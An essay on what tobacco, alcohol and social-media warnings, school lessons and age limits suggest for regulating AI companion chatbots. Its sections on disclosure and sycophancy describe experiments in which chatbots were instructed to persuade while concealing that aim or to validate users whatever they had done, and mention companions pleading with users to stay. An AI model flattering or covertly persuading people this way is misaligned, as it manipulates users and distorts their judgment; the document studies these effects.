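In 1965 Congress required the first American cigarette warning, a line of small print on the side of the pack warning that cigarettes "may be hazardous to your health". By 1981 the Federal Trade Commission had concluded that it was overexposed, outdated, abstract and not personally relevant, according to *Young Adults’ Perceptions of Cigarette Warning Labels*. Congress then replaced it with four rotating messages. Some named diseases such as lung cancer, but all were still plain text on the side of the pack.

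Canada introduced picture warnings on cigarette packs in 2001. Since 2012 they have covered three quarters of the front and back of the pack, and 16 versions rotate. *Evaluating early implementation of the innovative Canadian policy of cigarette stick warnings* points out that rotation matters because any warning becomes less effective as people get used to it. Frequency also matters, and someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day takes out the pack about 7,000 times a year, usually just before lighting one.

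*Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (Brewer, Hall and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomized trial that compared picture warnings with text warnings among 2,149 American smokers. Participants brought their cigarettes to weekly visits for four weeks, and staff stuck a warning on each pack. Half the smokers got a standard text warning on the side. The others got a picture and a specific health claim across the top half of the front and back. In the picture group, 40% tried to quit for at least a day, compared with 34% in the text group (odds ratio 1.29, confidence interval 1.09 to 1.54). By the end, 5.7% of the picture group had not smoked for a week, compared with 3.8% of the text group.

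That is about two more smokers quitting in every hundred, at very little cost. But participants reported their own smoking, and four weeks is too short to show how many of those who quit started again.

The pictures increased fear, thoughts about the harms of smoking and conversations about quitting. They did not work by teaching smokers about the risks, since both groups rated their chances of being harmed about equally. UNC's *Picture warnings on cigarette packs change behavior* reports the same team's follow-up analysis, which concluded that pictures work because they are upsetting and memorable. Reminding people of something they already know can therefore change what they do, at least if it frightens them.

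*Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers’ Cognitions* (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021) reports a second, less encouraging trial of 357 daily smokers who had said they were not ready to quit. For three months, the researchers supplied them with cigarettes in packs with Australian picture warnings, blank packs or ordinary American packs. The pictures made smokers think about quitting more often but had no detectable effect on whether they quit or how much they smoked. With fewer than 130 people in each group, however, the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Brewer and colleagues found.

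The evidence from whole countries is disputed. *Cigarette Graphic Warning Labels and Smoking Prevalence in Canada* (Huang, Chaloupka and Fong, 2014) compared how smoking changed in Canada after picture warnings arrived with how it changed in the United States, which had no picture warnings. It estimated that the picture warnings reduced Canada's smoking rate by 2.9 to 4.7 percentage points, a relative fall of 12% to 20%.

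But the real price of cigarettes in Canada also rose by almost 70% between December 2000 and December 2003, as Irvine and Nguyen (2021) point out in *Shock and awe or incentive-compatible harm reduction?* Even with a price elasticity of only −0.2, that would reduce consumption by 14%. Irvine and Nguyen analyzed monthly cigarette sales instead of surveys, controlled for price, and found no significant effect of the pictures. Sales fell by just 1.7% in 2001, the first year with the pictures, and by 14.6% over the following two years. The pictures may well have helped, but probably by less than Huang and colleagues estimated.

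### The alcohol labels that Yukon took off the bottles

One government-run store sells nearly all the alcohol that people in Whitehorse, the capital of Yukon in northern Canada, buy to drink at home. This made the town a good place to test labels on a whole population. Since 1991 the store's bottles had carried a small text warning about drinking in pregnancy. Zhao, Stockwell and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Alcohol Warning Labels on Population Alcohol Consumption*, measured how sales changed when larger, more colourful labels replaced that warning.

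The new labels were bright yellow with a red border. One warned that alcohol can cause cancer, including breast and colon cancer. Another gave Canada's guidelines for low-risk drinking, and a third showed how many standard drinks the container held. Only about a quarter of customers knew beforehand that alcohol causes cancer, according to *Improving Knowledge that Alcohol Can Cause Cancer is Associated with Consumer Support*.

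The researchers planned to use the labels for eight months, starting on 20 November 2017. Labelling stopped after one month because alcohol industry bodies complained that the labels were "defaming" their products. It resumed the following April without the cancer warning and ended in July 2018. In all, about 300,000 labels went onto 98% of the containers the store sold.

Zhao and colleagues compared sales per adult in Whitehorse with earlier sales there and with sales in the rest of Yukon and the neighbouring Northwest Territories, which kept their old labels. Over the labelling period, including the interruption, sales in Whitehorse were 6.3% lower than expected. Sales of products without the new labels rose by 6.9%. Some customers may have switched to avoid the warnings, although these products made up only about 3% of sales.

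The timing makes it harder to credit the labels. Sales were about 2% lower in the first two months, when the cancer warning was in use. They were 11% lower from April to July, when only the milder labels were in use, and 12% lower after all the new labels were gone. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the effect built up over time and that news coverage of the dispute reinforced it. But something else may have been reducing sales in Whitehorse, and it is hard to tell with only one town in the experiment. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that there is little evidence that the warning the United States introduced in 1989 changed how much Americans drink.

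The labels did inform people. CISUR (2020), the Canadian research institute that co-led the study, reports that customers who bought labelled alcohol better remembered the cancer risk and the drinking guidelines. But because of the industry's complaints, the study could not measure how eight months of a cancer warning would have affected sales.

### Telling people that a chatbot is an AI

A label identifying a chatbot as an AI is more like one identifying a bottle as alcohol. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested such a label on 1,500 British adults, who each talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no label. A second saw a prominent AI label before the conversation and a banner throughout it. A third also saw the chatbot's instructions, which were to persuade them with facts and evidence and to conceal that aim.

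The conversation raised support for the policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with the AI label, so the label gave no protection. Almost 98% of people who saw the label remembered it afterwards. But 98% to 99% of every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI.

Showing people the instructions halved the effect, to 6.3 points. People who saw them also argued back more and rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative. A disclosure can therefore work if it tells people something they didn't know about what the chatbot is trying to do. The benefit of disclosure might fade as people get used to it, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose policies on which people had proved easy to persuade.

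Regulators could require companies to disclose any instructions they give an AI companion, such as telling it to express sadness when the user leaves. Nobody has tested whether this disclosure would weaken users' attachment. It would also miss behaviour that no one wrote into the instructions, such as unintended sycophancy.

### Warning people about sycophancy

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant experiment for companions, reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They analyzed responses from 2,610 adults who had been in a dispute, for example over leaving a person out or interfering in someone else's business. Each participant sent eight messages about the dispute to GPT-4o, which was instructed to treat whatever the participant had done as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable.

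All participants talked to the same chatbot, and only the banner above the conversation differed. One group saw no banner. The second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." The third saw a warning that the chatbot was an AI and might agree with and validate them even when they were wrong. The fourth saw the same warning, plus a statement that this behavior had been shown to harm people's relationships and wellbeing.

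The table shows each banner's standardized effect compared with no banner.

| Outcome | AI only | Sycophancy warning | Sycophancy and its harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | no clear effect | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | no clear effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | no clear effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Willingness to use it again | no clear effect | −0.15 | −0.11 |
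| Belief that they were in the right | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

The two sycophancy warnings slightly changed what people thought of the chatbot. An effect of −0.18 moves the average person from the 50th percentile of trust to about the 43rd. But the warnings did not reliably make people less sure they were right or more willing to apologize and make amends. This is roughly the reverse of the cigarette trial, in which pictures changed behaviour without changing beliefs about harm.

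The experiment doesn't quite rule out an effect of the warnings on judgment. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect that would matter. For people's belief that they were right, the confidence intervals for the two sycophancy warnings extend to −0.19 and −0.20, so a small benefit is still possible, though it would probably not be enough to offset the effect of sycophancy. In the earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues on real quarrels, sycophancy raised people's confidence that they were right by about one point on a seven-point scale. If the standard deviation is around 1.5 points, an effect of −0.2 would reverse only 0.3 points of that increase.

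Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why the warnings failed. A warning affects how people evaluate a chatbot when they stop to think about it, but flattery may work by making them feel understood and cared for. The warnings did not reduce that feeling. People may also believe that flattery influences others but not themselves, so a general warning seems not to apply. Or a warning may make them wrongly believe that they understand the system and can safely rely on it.

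The first explanation fits earlier research, cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, showing that flattery influences people even when they know it is insincere. It would also explain why disclosure worked better in the experiment on policies, where participants had to reconsider an argument about the outside world. A person in a quarrel has to give up a pleasant belief about themselves. The wording may also have mattered, since "may agree with you" is vaguer than a copy of the chatbot's instructions to persuade.

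The same problem seems to arise in political conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues cite *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026), in which Marvel and Ju found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots caused.

All of this evidence comes from settings quite unlike companionship. Participants in the sycophancy experiment were adults who had one conversation, about a dispute, with a chatbot they didn't know. A warning might do more for someone who sees it every evening, or it might become as easy to ignore as the small print on a cigarette pack. Someone who has talked to the same character for a year may also care less whether it is objective. Participants were slightly less willing to use the chatbot again, which could matter over many months, but they were only stating an intention.

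### Could reminders make lonely users feel worse?

Public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that reminding users they are talking to an AI may do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes the paper. They did not test any reminders.

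They first argue that people in relationships with chatbots already know their companions aren't human and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it won't judge them or gossip. Confiding tends to deepen attachment, so a reminder that no human is listening could encourage the closeness it was meant to prevent.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also worry that reminders could cause distress. Some users feel supported by their companion but sad that it isn't a person, and regular reminders of this could worsen the loneliness of someone who has nobody else. The researchers fear that, in the most extreme case, a user might consider suicide as a way to join the chatbot. They point to a young person who died by suicide and expressed that wish in a final message. One message can't show that a reminder would make such a death more likely, and Campos-Castillo acknowledged in an interview,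 *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), that existing distress might explain both the chatbot use and the wish to escape reality.

The sycophancy experiment provides a little evidence against the idea that reminders deepen attachment or cause distress in typical adults. People who saw the AI banner felt just as understood and cared for as those who did not. But Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure distress, and few of their participants are likely to have depended on the chatbot for company. A trial among isolated users would be more informative, although researchers would have to monitor participants closely.

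There is also a reasonable case for reminders. Young children and people with delusions may be less certain than most adults that a chatbot isn't a person. If one in a thousand users were mistaken, that would be a million people for a chatbot with a billion users. A reminder costs the company almost nothing and doesn't stop anyone from continuing. It may also help by interrupting a long conversation, whatever its wording. According to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, one purpose Governor Kathy Hochul gave for the state's law was to "interrupt extended use".

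Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts. They want researchers to work out the best wording and timing, including when an app should not show a reminder. A reminder seems unlikely to hurt someone discussing holiday plans, but it might hurt a user who has just described feeling abandoned.

### What the new laws require

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and applies to users of all ages. Under the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), an operator must notify users at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours during continuing interactions. The notice must say that they are not communicating with a human. It does not have to say that the chatbot can't feel human emotion, although Campos-Castillo told Higley that it does.

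California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026 and requires less for adults. Under the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), operators must tell users that the chatbot isn't human only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Someone who downloads an app advertised as an AI girlfriend may therefore never see a notice. Operators must tell users they know to be minors that the chatbot is an AI, and must remind them of this and suggest a break at least every three hours. Operators must also give a warning about as vague as the American cigarette warning of 1965, stating that companions may not be suitable for some minors.

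According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier version of the state's bill would have required reminders for all users and made operators take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use. The final law includes neither requirement.

Most people will never see the repeated reminder because of the three-hour interval. Even the heaviest user in the month-long trial by MIT and OpenAI spent 28 minutes a day with ChatGPT. The reminder might reach some of the heaviest users of companion apps, but someone who talks to a companion for half an hour six times a day could miss it.

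Similarly, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers since 2 August 2026 to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI. This may help where people can't tell, for example on the telephone, but this kind of disclosure made no difference in the British experiment.

Warning labels for social media are closer to cigarette warnings because they mention a harm. Minnesota's law, which was due to take effect in July 2026, requires a state-written warning every time anyone opens a social media site, according to NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). A sample warning in MPR News' *Tech industry sues to stop Minnesota’s social media health warning law* (2026) tells users that the app may repeatedly show similar or upsetting content, which may affect their mental health. Vilcarino's *Scroll With Caution* (2026) reports that New York has passed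 a law requiring a mental health warning when users open an app with features such as infinite scroll, and at various points during use. California will require warnings after extended use from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Where We Stand Social Media Access Laws*.

In *Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026), Minnesota's lawyers argue that social media companies are fighting warning labels much as cigarette makers did. NetChoice's lawsuit over Minnesota's warning-label law was still pending in August, and a federal court has paused a similar law in Colorado.

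| Label | What it tells people | When they see it |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian cigarette warnings | Specific diseases, with large pictures | Whenever they take out the pack |
| Yukon alcohol labels | Cancer risk (for one month), drinking limits, drinks per container | On almost every container |
| New York notice for companions | They are not talking to a human | Once a day, and every three hours in a long session |
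| California notice for minors | The chatbot is an AI, and they should take a break | Every three hours in a long session |
| Minnesota social media warning | Possible harm to mental health | Every time they open the site |

The companion notices don't mention any harm, contain nothing new for most users, and appear rarely. The Minnesota label appears more often and mentions health, but there is no evidence yet on whether it changes how much people use social media.

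A government could write a stronger warning for companions, but it would struggle to find a claim as strong as "smoking causes lung cancer". In the trials so far, companions did not damage the average user's mental health, so the strongest banner in the sycophancy experiment, which mentioned harm to wellbeing, already overstated the evidence a little. A more accurate warning might say that chatbots take users' side far more often than other people do. That would be specific and probably new to many users, but it wouldn't frighten them, and cigarette pictures seem to have worked largely through fear. A warning upsetting enough to have the same effect could also distress the isolated users whom Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about.

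The suggestion to take a break may be the most useful part of California's notice, because it gives the user something to do. Companies could test it on adults the same way they could test a limit on notifications. From July 2027, SB 243 will require operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, but not how many users stopped talking after a reminder.

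## Does classroom teaching or public campaigning change behaviour?

Most school lessons about smoking had little or no lasting effect on whether teenagers smoked. Lessons in general social skills did better in a few trials, and some large television campaigns seem to have reduced smoking. A two-hour workshop on AI made French pupils question a chatbot's science answers more, but the pupils did not use the chatbot for companionship in that study.

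### What kinds of smoking lessons worked

*Can programmes delivered in school prevent young people from starting to smoke?* is the main review of school lessons on preventing smoking. It covers 134 randomized trials with 428,293 young people. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, released it in 2013 and still listed it as the current version in mid-2026.

In 49 of the trials, researchers followed only pupils who had never smoked. Up to a year after the lessons, pupils who had taken them were about as likely to have started smoking as those who had not (odds ratio 0.94, confidence interval 0.85 to 1.05). At the longest follow-up, the odds of having started were 12% lower among pupils who had taken the lessons (odds ratio 0.88, confidence interval 0.82 to 0.96). The effect may have shown up late because few pupils start smoking in any one year.

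The average hides large differences between types of lesson. The table gives the odds ratios for starting to smoke, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Type of lesson | What pupils learn | Up to one year | Longest follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | Facts about smoking | 0.12 (0.00 to 14.87) | no clear effect |
| Social influence | How to resist friends and advertising | 1.00 (0.88 to 1.13) | no clear effect |
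| Social competence | General skills, such as solving problems and coping with stress | no clear effect | 0.52 (0.30 to 0.88) |
| Competence and influence | Both sets of skills | 0.49 (0.28 to 0.87) | 0.50 (0.28 to 0.87) |
| Multimodal | Lessons combined with work in families or the community | 0.89 (0.73 to 1.08) | no clear effect |

Cochrane calls information-only lessons ineffective, but the short-term figure comes from a single trial whose result is consistent with anything from near-total prevention of smoking to a fifteenfold increase in the odds of it. The evidence against social influence lessons is much stronger, because 25 trials together found an effect of almost exactly zero.

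A few hours of combined lessons may halve the odds of starting to smoke, which would be a remarkably large effect, but only six trials tested these lessons at up to one year. Developers of such programmes have also often run the trials themselves. Extra sessions in later years didn't make lessons more effective overall.

The results were also worse when researchers counted every pupil, including those who already smoked. In 15 such trials, pupils who had the lessons smoked 0.04 standard deviations more in the first year than those who didn't. That difference is too small to matter much, but it doesn't suggest that the lessons reduced smoking.

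### The Hutchinson trial

The most thorough test of social influence lessons took 15 years and cost $15 million. Researchers at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle randomly assigned 40 school districts in Washington State to teach either these lessons or their usual health lessons. They followed 8,388 children from third grade, at about age eight, until two years after high school, and still had data on 94% of them at the end (Peterson and colleagues, 2000, *Hutchinson Smoking Prevention Project*).

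The lessons were lively and continued into high school. According to Fred Hutch's *Landmark School-Based 'Social Influences' Smoking-Prevention Program Found Not to Work* (2000), third graders put on puppet plays about second-hand smoke, and seventh and eighth graders practised turning down tobacco. Ninth graders acted out testimony from lawsuits against tobacco companies to learn how the industry had hidden the dangers of smoking. More than 99% of the trained teachers taught the programme.

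The programme made no visible difference. In the last year of high school, 24.4% of girls in the districts that had it smoked daily, compared with 24.7% of girls in the other districts. For boys, the figures were 26.3% and 26.7%. There was no significant difference two years later, either.

The National Academies' *Ending the Tobacco Problem* (2007) calls these findings "impossible to interpret" because Peterson and colleagues did not report whether the lessons had worked earlier. Earlier results would help explain the failure, but a programme whose benefits disappear by age 18 has still failed to prevent smoking. Early benefits may usually fade. Education Week's *Smoking-Prevention Programs in Schools Found Ineffective for Teens* (2005) describes a review of eight evaluations in which children smoked less soon after the lessons, but as much as other students by 12th grade.

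Peterson called the results definitive, which slightly overstates them. The confidence intervals include reductions in daily smoking of up to 4.4 percentage points among girls and 5.5 among boys. If the average effect in the Cochrane review applied to daily smoking, it would be a reduction of about 2 points, which even this trial was too small to detect.

### Lessons on drugs and alcohol

Drug Abuse Resistance Education (D.A.R.E.), which sent police officers into American classrooms to teach children to refuse drugs, became the country's most widely used programme of its kind. *How effective is drug abuse resistance education?* (1994) covers eight rigorous evaluations, in which the standardized effect on drug use ranged from 0.00 to 0.11. *A multivariate approach to a meta-analytic review* (2009) covers 20 studies and also reports an overall effect below what researchers call small. D.A.R.E.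 has since adopted a different curriculum, so these results don't measure the effect of what it teaches now.

School lessons on alcohol have a mixed record. David Foxcroft and Alexander Tsertsvadze reviewed 53 trials for Cochrane in 2011. Six of 11 programmes about alcohol alone, and 14 of 39 covering several risks, reduced drinking more than ordinary lessons did. Foxcroft and Tsertsvadze found no clear pattern distinguishing the successful programmes from the others, so a school could choose a programme that looks much like a successful one and still get no benefit.

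### Newer evidence from California and from vaping

California has paid schools to teach tobacco prevention since 1989 and expanded the programme after voters approved a higher tobacco tax in 2016. *California's School-Based Tobacco Use Prevention Program after Proposition 56* (Zhu, Braden and colleagues, 2026) used a survey of 160,106 students in 358 schools. After adjusting for differences between students and schools, it found that 6.5% of students in funded schools used tobacco, compared with 8.1% in other schools. UC San Diego's *Expanded School-Based Program Linked to Lower Youth Tobacco Use Rates in California* puts vaping at 5.4% in funded schools and 7.0% in others, and notes that the state departments behind the programme paid for the study.

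This difference is hard to attribute to lessons alone. In funded schools, 71.0% of students said they had received tobacco education, compared with 63.8% elsewhere. Even if the lessons stopped all tobacco use among the extra 7.2% of students, about 8% of whom would otherwise have used tobacco, overall use would fall by only 0.6 percentage points. The actual difference was 1.6 points. Either the funded schools taught much better lessons and did other useful things, or their students differed in ways that the adjustment missed.

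A survey taken at one point in time can't show which of these explanations is right. Schools compete for the grants, so those that win may be better organized or more concerned about students' health. But *School Staff Perspectives on Tobacco Prevention* (Sun, Acevedo and colleagues, 2025) found that more of the money went to regions where more young people used tobacco, which would make the programme look worse than it is. The results have also changed over time. *Evaluation of the Tobacco-Use Prevention Education (TUPE) program in California* (McMenamin, Cummins and colleagues, 2018) found 18% lower odds of tobacco use in funded schools, but it mentions an earlier evaluation that found more tobacco use in those schools.

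The most impressive recent result is from a randomized trial of lessons on vaping. In *A cluster randomised controlled trial of a school-based eHealth intervention*, Gardner, Newton and colleagues assigned 40 Australian schools, with 5,157 students aged about 13, to either four online lessons called OurFutures or their usual health education. A year later, students who had taken the lessons had 65% lower odds of having vaped in the past 12 months (confidence interval 34% to 82%). The lessons combined facts about vaping with practice in refusing it, according to the University of Sydney's *Sydney-led school program reduces the odds of teen vaping by 65 percent* (2025).

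The effect may well be smaller elsewhere. Several of the researchers developed the programme, which the university has commercialized, and two are directors of the non-profit company that distributes it. The trial took place only in independent and Catholic schools. ANZCTR's *Replication trial of the OurFutures Vaping Program* (2025), an entry in the Australian and New Zealand trials registry, describes a second trial in government schools. But the Australian government had already committed to offering the lessons to more than 3,000 schools.

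Cochrane is much less sure that such lessons work. Its July 2026 review of vaping programmes, *What are the most effective ways to prevent children and adolescents from...*, combines an Australian trial, apparently of OurFutures, with a Swedish one. It reports figures of 31% for students in the programmes and 33% for comparison groups, and rates the evidence as very uncertain. In *A pilot stratified cluster randomized trial* (Dalisay, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026), four video lessons in Guam made students less open to vaping after three months but did not significantly reduce the number who started.

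Helping young people who already vaped worked better than the lessons. In an American trial that Cochrane describes, 45% of those who received a text-message programme were still vaping at the end, compared with 62% of the others. Like the evidence on lessons, this result comes from only one trial.

### Television campaigns

In the tobacco reviews, public campaigns did better on average than school lessons and were associated with about 15% lower odds of being a smoker. The best known was the American "truth" campaign, which began nationally in 2000 with money from the 1998 settlement between US states and tobacco companies. Its advertisements attacked the industry instead of lecturing teenagers. In one, young people piled up body bags outside Philip Morris's headquarters to represent the people tobacco kills each day.

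Matthew Farrelly and colleagues (2005) compared parts of the country where the advertisements ran more and less often. Smoking among American secondary school students fell from 25.3% to 18.0% between 1999 and 2002, and they attributed about 22% of this fall, or 1.6 percentage points, to the campaign. They adjusted for cigarette prices and other influences, but places that saw more of the advertisements may have differed in other ways.

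The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention aimed a later campaign, "Tips From Former Smokers", at adults. Its advertisements showed people who had lost limbs or their voices because of smoking and gave a phone number for help with quitting. Tim McAfee and colleagues (2013) surveyed smokers before and after the first three months of advertisements. The share who had recently tried to quit rose from 31.1% to 34.8%.

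The whole country could see those advertisements, so there was no real comparison group. The following year, the agency bought extra advertising in randomly chosen areas, where 38.9% of smokers tried to quit, compared with 34.9% elsewhere. This is stronger evidence that the campaign prompted people to try, though many of them will have relapsed.

A University of Vermont project tested whether media campaigns make smoking lessons more effective. Children in two communities received lessons along with television and radio messages designed for their age group, while children in two similar communities received only the lessons. The Health Project reports that the messages reduced smoking by over 30% through the end of high school. But the researchers had not assigned the communities randomly. Members of the same team later ran a campaign in randomly chosen media markets and found no effect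 on youth smoking.

The contrast between classrooms and campaigns is therefore less clear than the averages suggest. Most of the evidence on lessons comes from randomized trials, which tend to produce disappointing results, while most of the evidence on campaigns comes from other kinds of study. California's programme also looks successful in non-randomized comparisons of schools. Campaigns do have one practical advantage, since they can repeat a message for years and reach people long after they leave school.

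### Why tobacco companies paid for youth education

Tobacco companies began funding programmes against youth smoking in the 1980s. Anne Landman and colleagues (2002) studied the industry's internal documents and concluded that the main aim was political. The programmes made the companies look responsible and gave legislators a reason to put off taxes and advertising bans. They also presented smoking as a choice for adults, which may make it more attractive to teenagers. They said little about addiction or the companies' marketing.

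Philip Morris ran an anti-smoking television campaign called "Think. Don't Smoke" from 1998. Farrelly and colleagues (2002) found that teenagers who had seen it viewed tobacco companies more favourably and were more open to smoking, while those who had seen the "truth" campaign were more opposed to tobacco. Teenagers who are already interested in smoking may notice such advertisements more, so this doesn't prove the Philip Morris campaign backfired.

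A larger study by Melanie Wakefield and colleagues (2006) avoided that problem by measuring how often the companies' advertisements ran in each area. Advertisements aimed at teenagers had little effect. Where advertisements urging parents to talk to their children ran more often, older students thought smoking less harmful and were more likely to have smoked in the past month.

The companies funded stronger programmes as well as weak ones. From the late 1990s, Philip Morris and Brown & Williamson paid schools to use Life Skills Training, one of the best-known programmes that teach both social competence and resistance to social influence. Lev Mandel and colleagues (2006) argue from company documents that the programme suited the companies because it did not criticize the industry. Even a good lesson can therefore serve a company's interests if it replaces a tax or a campaign like "truth".

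### What AI literacy lessons have changed

AI literacy means understanding how AI systems work, where they fail and how to use them sensibly. The shortest lesson in a published experiment took about four minutes. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), Estonian students in their last year of school read either a text about how ChatGPT works and goes wrong or a brief general introduction to it. They then decided whether to accept ChatGPT's answers to eight maths puzzles, and four of those answers were wrong.

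Students who had read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. They also rejected more of the correct answers, 37% compared with 19%. The text seems to have made them more suspicious of ChatGPT without making them better at spotting its mistakes. With only 36 students, the experiment could have been too small to detect a useful effect.

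Encouraging general distrust has failed elsewhere too. TRR 318, a German research centre, describes experiments in which people classified images with the help of an AI whose advice got worse over time. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to lower it.

Practice may work better than reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, of whom 76 took a two-hour workshop. Those 76 learned why chatbots make mistakes, then practised predicting whether a question would get a good answer, checking the reply and trying again. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested question, and half of these questions left out important details.

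Pupils from the workshop accepted 52% of the poor questions, compared with 67% for other pupils. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for other pupils. Their final answers scored only slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the school timetable, not randomly, and did not measure how good the pupils were at science beforehand. They also left out 27 pupils who had attended the workshop but missed the test. So the workshop's effect may be smaller than these figures suggest. Two days is also too short to show whether the habits lasted.

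The workshop had little effect on pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI, and those answers did not predict how well the pupils did. A school that judged the lessons by questionnaire would have missed the change in behaviour. But evaluators of AI training for educators still rely mainly on self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews, according to *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). That study instead examined more than 17,000 messages from chatbots that 87 educators had built during a course.

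None of these experiments covered companionship, and Clerc and colleagues say they did not teach pupils to detect sycophancy. A careful student can find the right answer to a maths puzzle, but someone who has quarrelled with a friend has no answer to check and may not want one. The warnings in the sycophancy experiment already contained what a short lesson would teach, yet people judged their own quarrels much as before.

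### Who pays for AI lessons

AI companies fund some of this teaching. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a large US union, announced a $23 million academy to train teachers to use AI, with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had also partnered with Common Sense Media in 2024 to produce AI guidance for families and schools.

AI companies have a more reasonable claim to be in schools than tobacco companies did, since students can benefit from using AI well. Their money could still influence what gets taught. A company has more reason to fund lessons on writing better prompts, which create more capable customers, than lessons on how it profits from users' attachment, which might lose it some. Company funding is not evidence that a particular curriculum is biased, but schools can reduce the risk of bias by having people without such funding choose the content and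 test the results.

### What a lesson about companions could copy

The smoking trials suggest that teaching general social skills works better than describing a product's dangers. To curb companion use, schools might have students practise how to start a conversation, apologize or ask for help. These skills would be useful even if chatbots turned out to be harmless. Schools could also pair students who don't know each other, since in the Canadian trial, texting a fellow student reduced loneliness more than talking to a chatbot.

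One idea from the French workshop is to let students practise on a real chatbot. They could describe an invented quarrel, then ask the chatbot to make the other person's case and compare the two replies. They could also practise leaving when a character pleads with them to stay. Similar role-play in the Hutchinson trial didn't work, so these exercises may not change how teenagers use chatbots at home.

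The "truth" campaign suggests that explaining how companies make money from users' attachment could help. People resisted a persuasive chatbot better when they saw its instructions. But the Hutchinson lessons also covered the tobacco industry's deceptions and did not reduce smoking, and teenagers may find it harder to resent a company whose chatbot helps with their homework. For students who already want to use a companion less, a text-message programme like the one for vaping looks more promising than any lesson.

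A trial would need to assign whole schools randomly, because students talk to each other about what they learn. It would also need to be large. If 30% of students used companions for social purposes and the lessons reduced the odds by 12%, as in the Cochrane review, the share would fall to 27.4%. Researchers would need about 4,700 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop, even if they could assign students individually.

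Students at the same school tend to behave alike, so each extra student from a school adds less information. With 100 students per school and a correlation of 0.01 between schoolmates, the required number of students roughly doubles. The trial would then need about 19,000 students in 190 schools, nearly five times as many schools as the OurFutures trial.

A smaller trial could test whether the lessons improve judgment. A month after the lessons, students would talk to a sycophantic chatbot, controlled by the researchers, about a disagreement they had with someone. The researchers would record whether the students asked for the other person's side and whether they later apologized. The trial would need about 400 students per group to detect a standardized effect of 0.2, and more to account for similarities between students at the same school. Parents would have to consent, and the researchers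 would have to tell students afterwards that the chatbot had been flattering them.

If that worked, the larger trial would be worth paying for. It should follow students for several years, use chat logs from those willing to share them, and test whether the lessons make distressed students less likely to ask anyone for help.

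## What do age limits and limits on time and place achieve?

Raising the minimum purchase age to 21 seems to have reduced smoking and fatal car crashes among young Americans, even though many still get cigarettes and alcohol from friends. Limits on digital products have a weaker record. South Korea's night-time gaming curfew made little practical difference, and most Australian children under 16 were still using social media months after a law barred them from having accounts. From July 2027, California will limit minors to two hours a day with each company's companion chatbots unless a parent changes the setting.

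### Why bans on selling to minors often fail

The studies that Akter and colleagues pooled showed no clear effect of youth access laws on smoking. An older pooled estimate, cited in *Preventing Smoking in Young People*, is also inconclusive. Smoking was 1.5 percentage points lower in communities that had tried to stop illegal sales, but the confidence interval ran from 6 points lower to about 3 points higher.

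One problem with age limits is that a teenager needs only one shop willing to sell. If 90% of a town's 20 shops obey the law, two still sell to minors, and teenagers tell each other which ones. Older friends can also buy for them. Bryan, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Do State Tobacco 21 Laws Work?*, report that over three quarters of American smokers aged 16 and 17 borrowed or stole cigarettes, or had someone else buy them.

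Reviewers disagree about how much better enforcement would help. Hoffman and Tan describe one review that found no fall in teenage smoking even where shops complied, and another that found the laws worked if governments enforced them strongly. The largest test came after 1992, when Congress threatened to withhold money from states that didn't enforce a minimum age of 18. *Enforcement of underage sales laws as a predictor of daily smoking* estimates that better compliance by shops between 1997 and 2003 reduced daily smoking among 10th graders by 20.8%. Cigarette prices rose and the "truth" anti-smoking campaign began in the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction came from enforcement.

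### Raising the tobacco age to 21

A 17-year-old has plenty of classmates who are 18 but very few who are 21. A higher age limit can therefore cut off supply through friends, which better policing of shops can't do.

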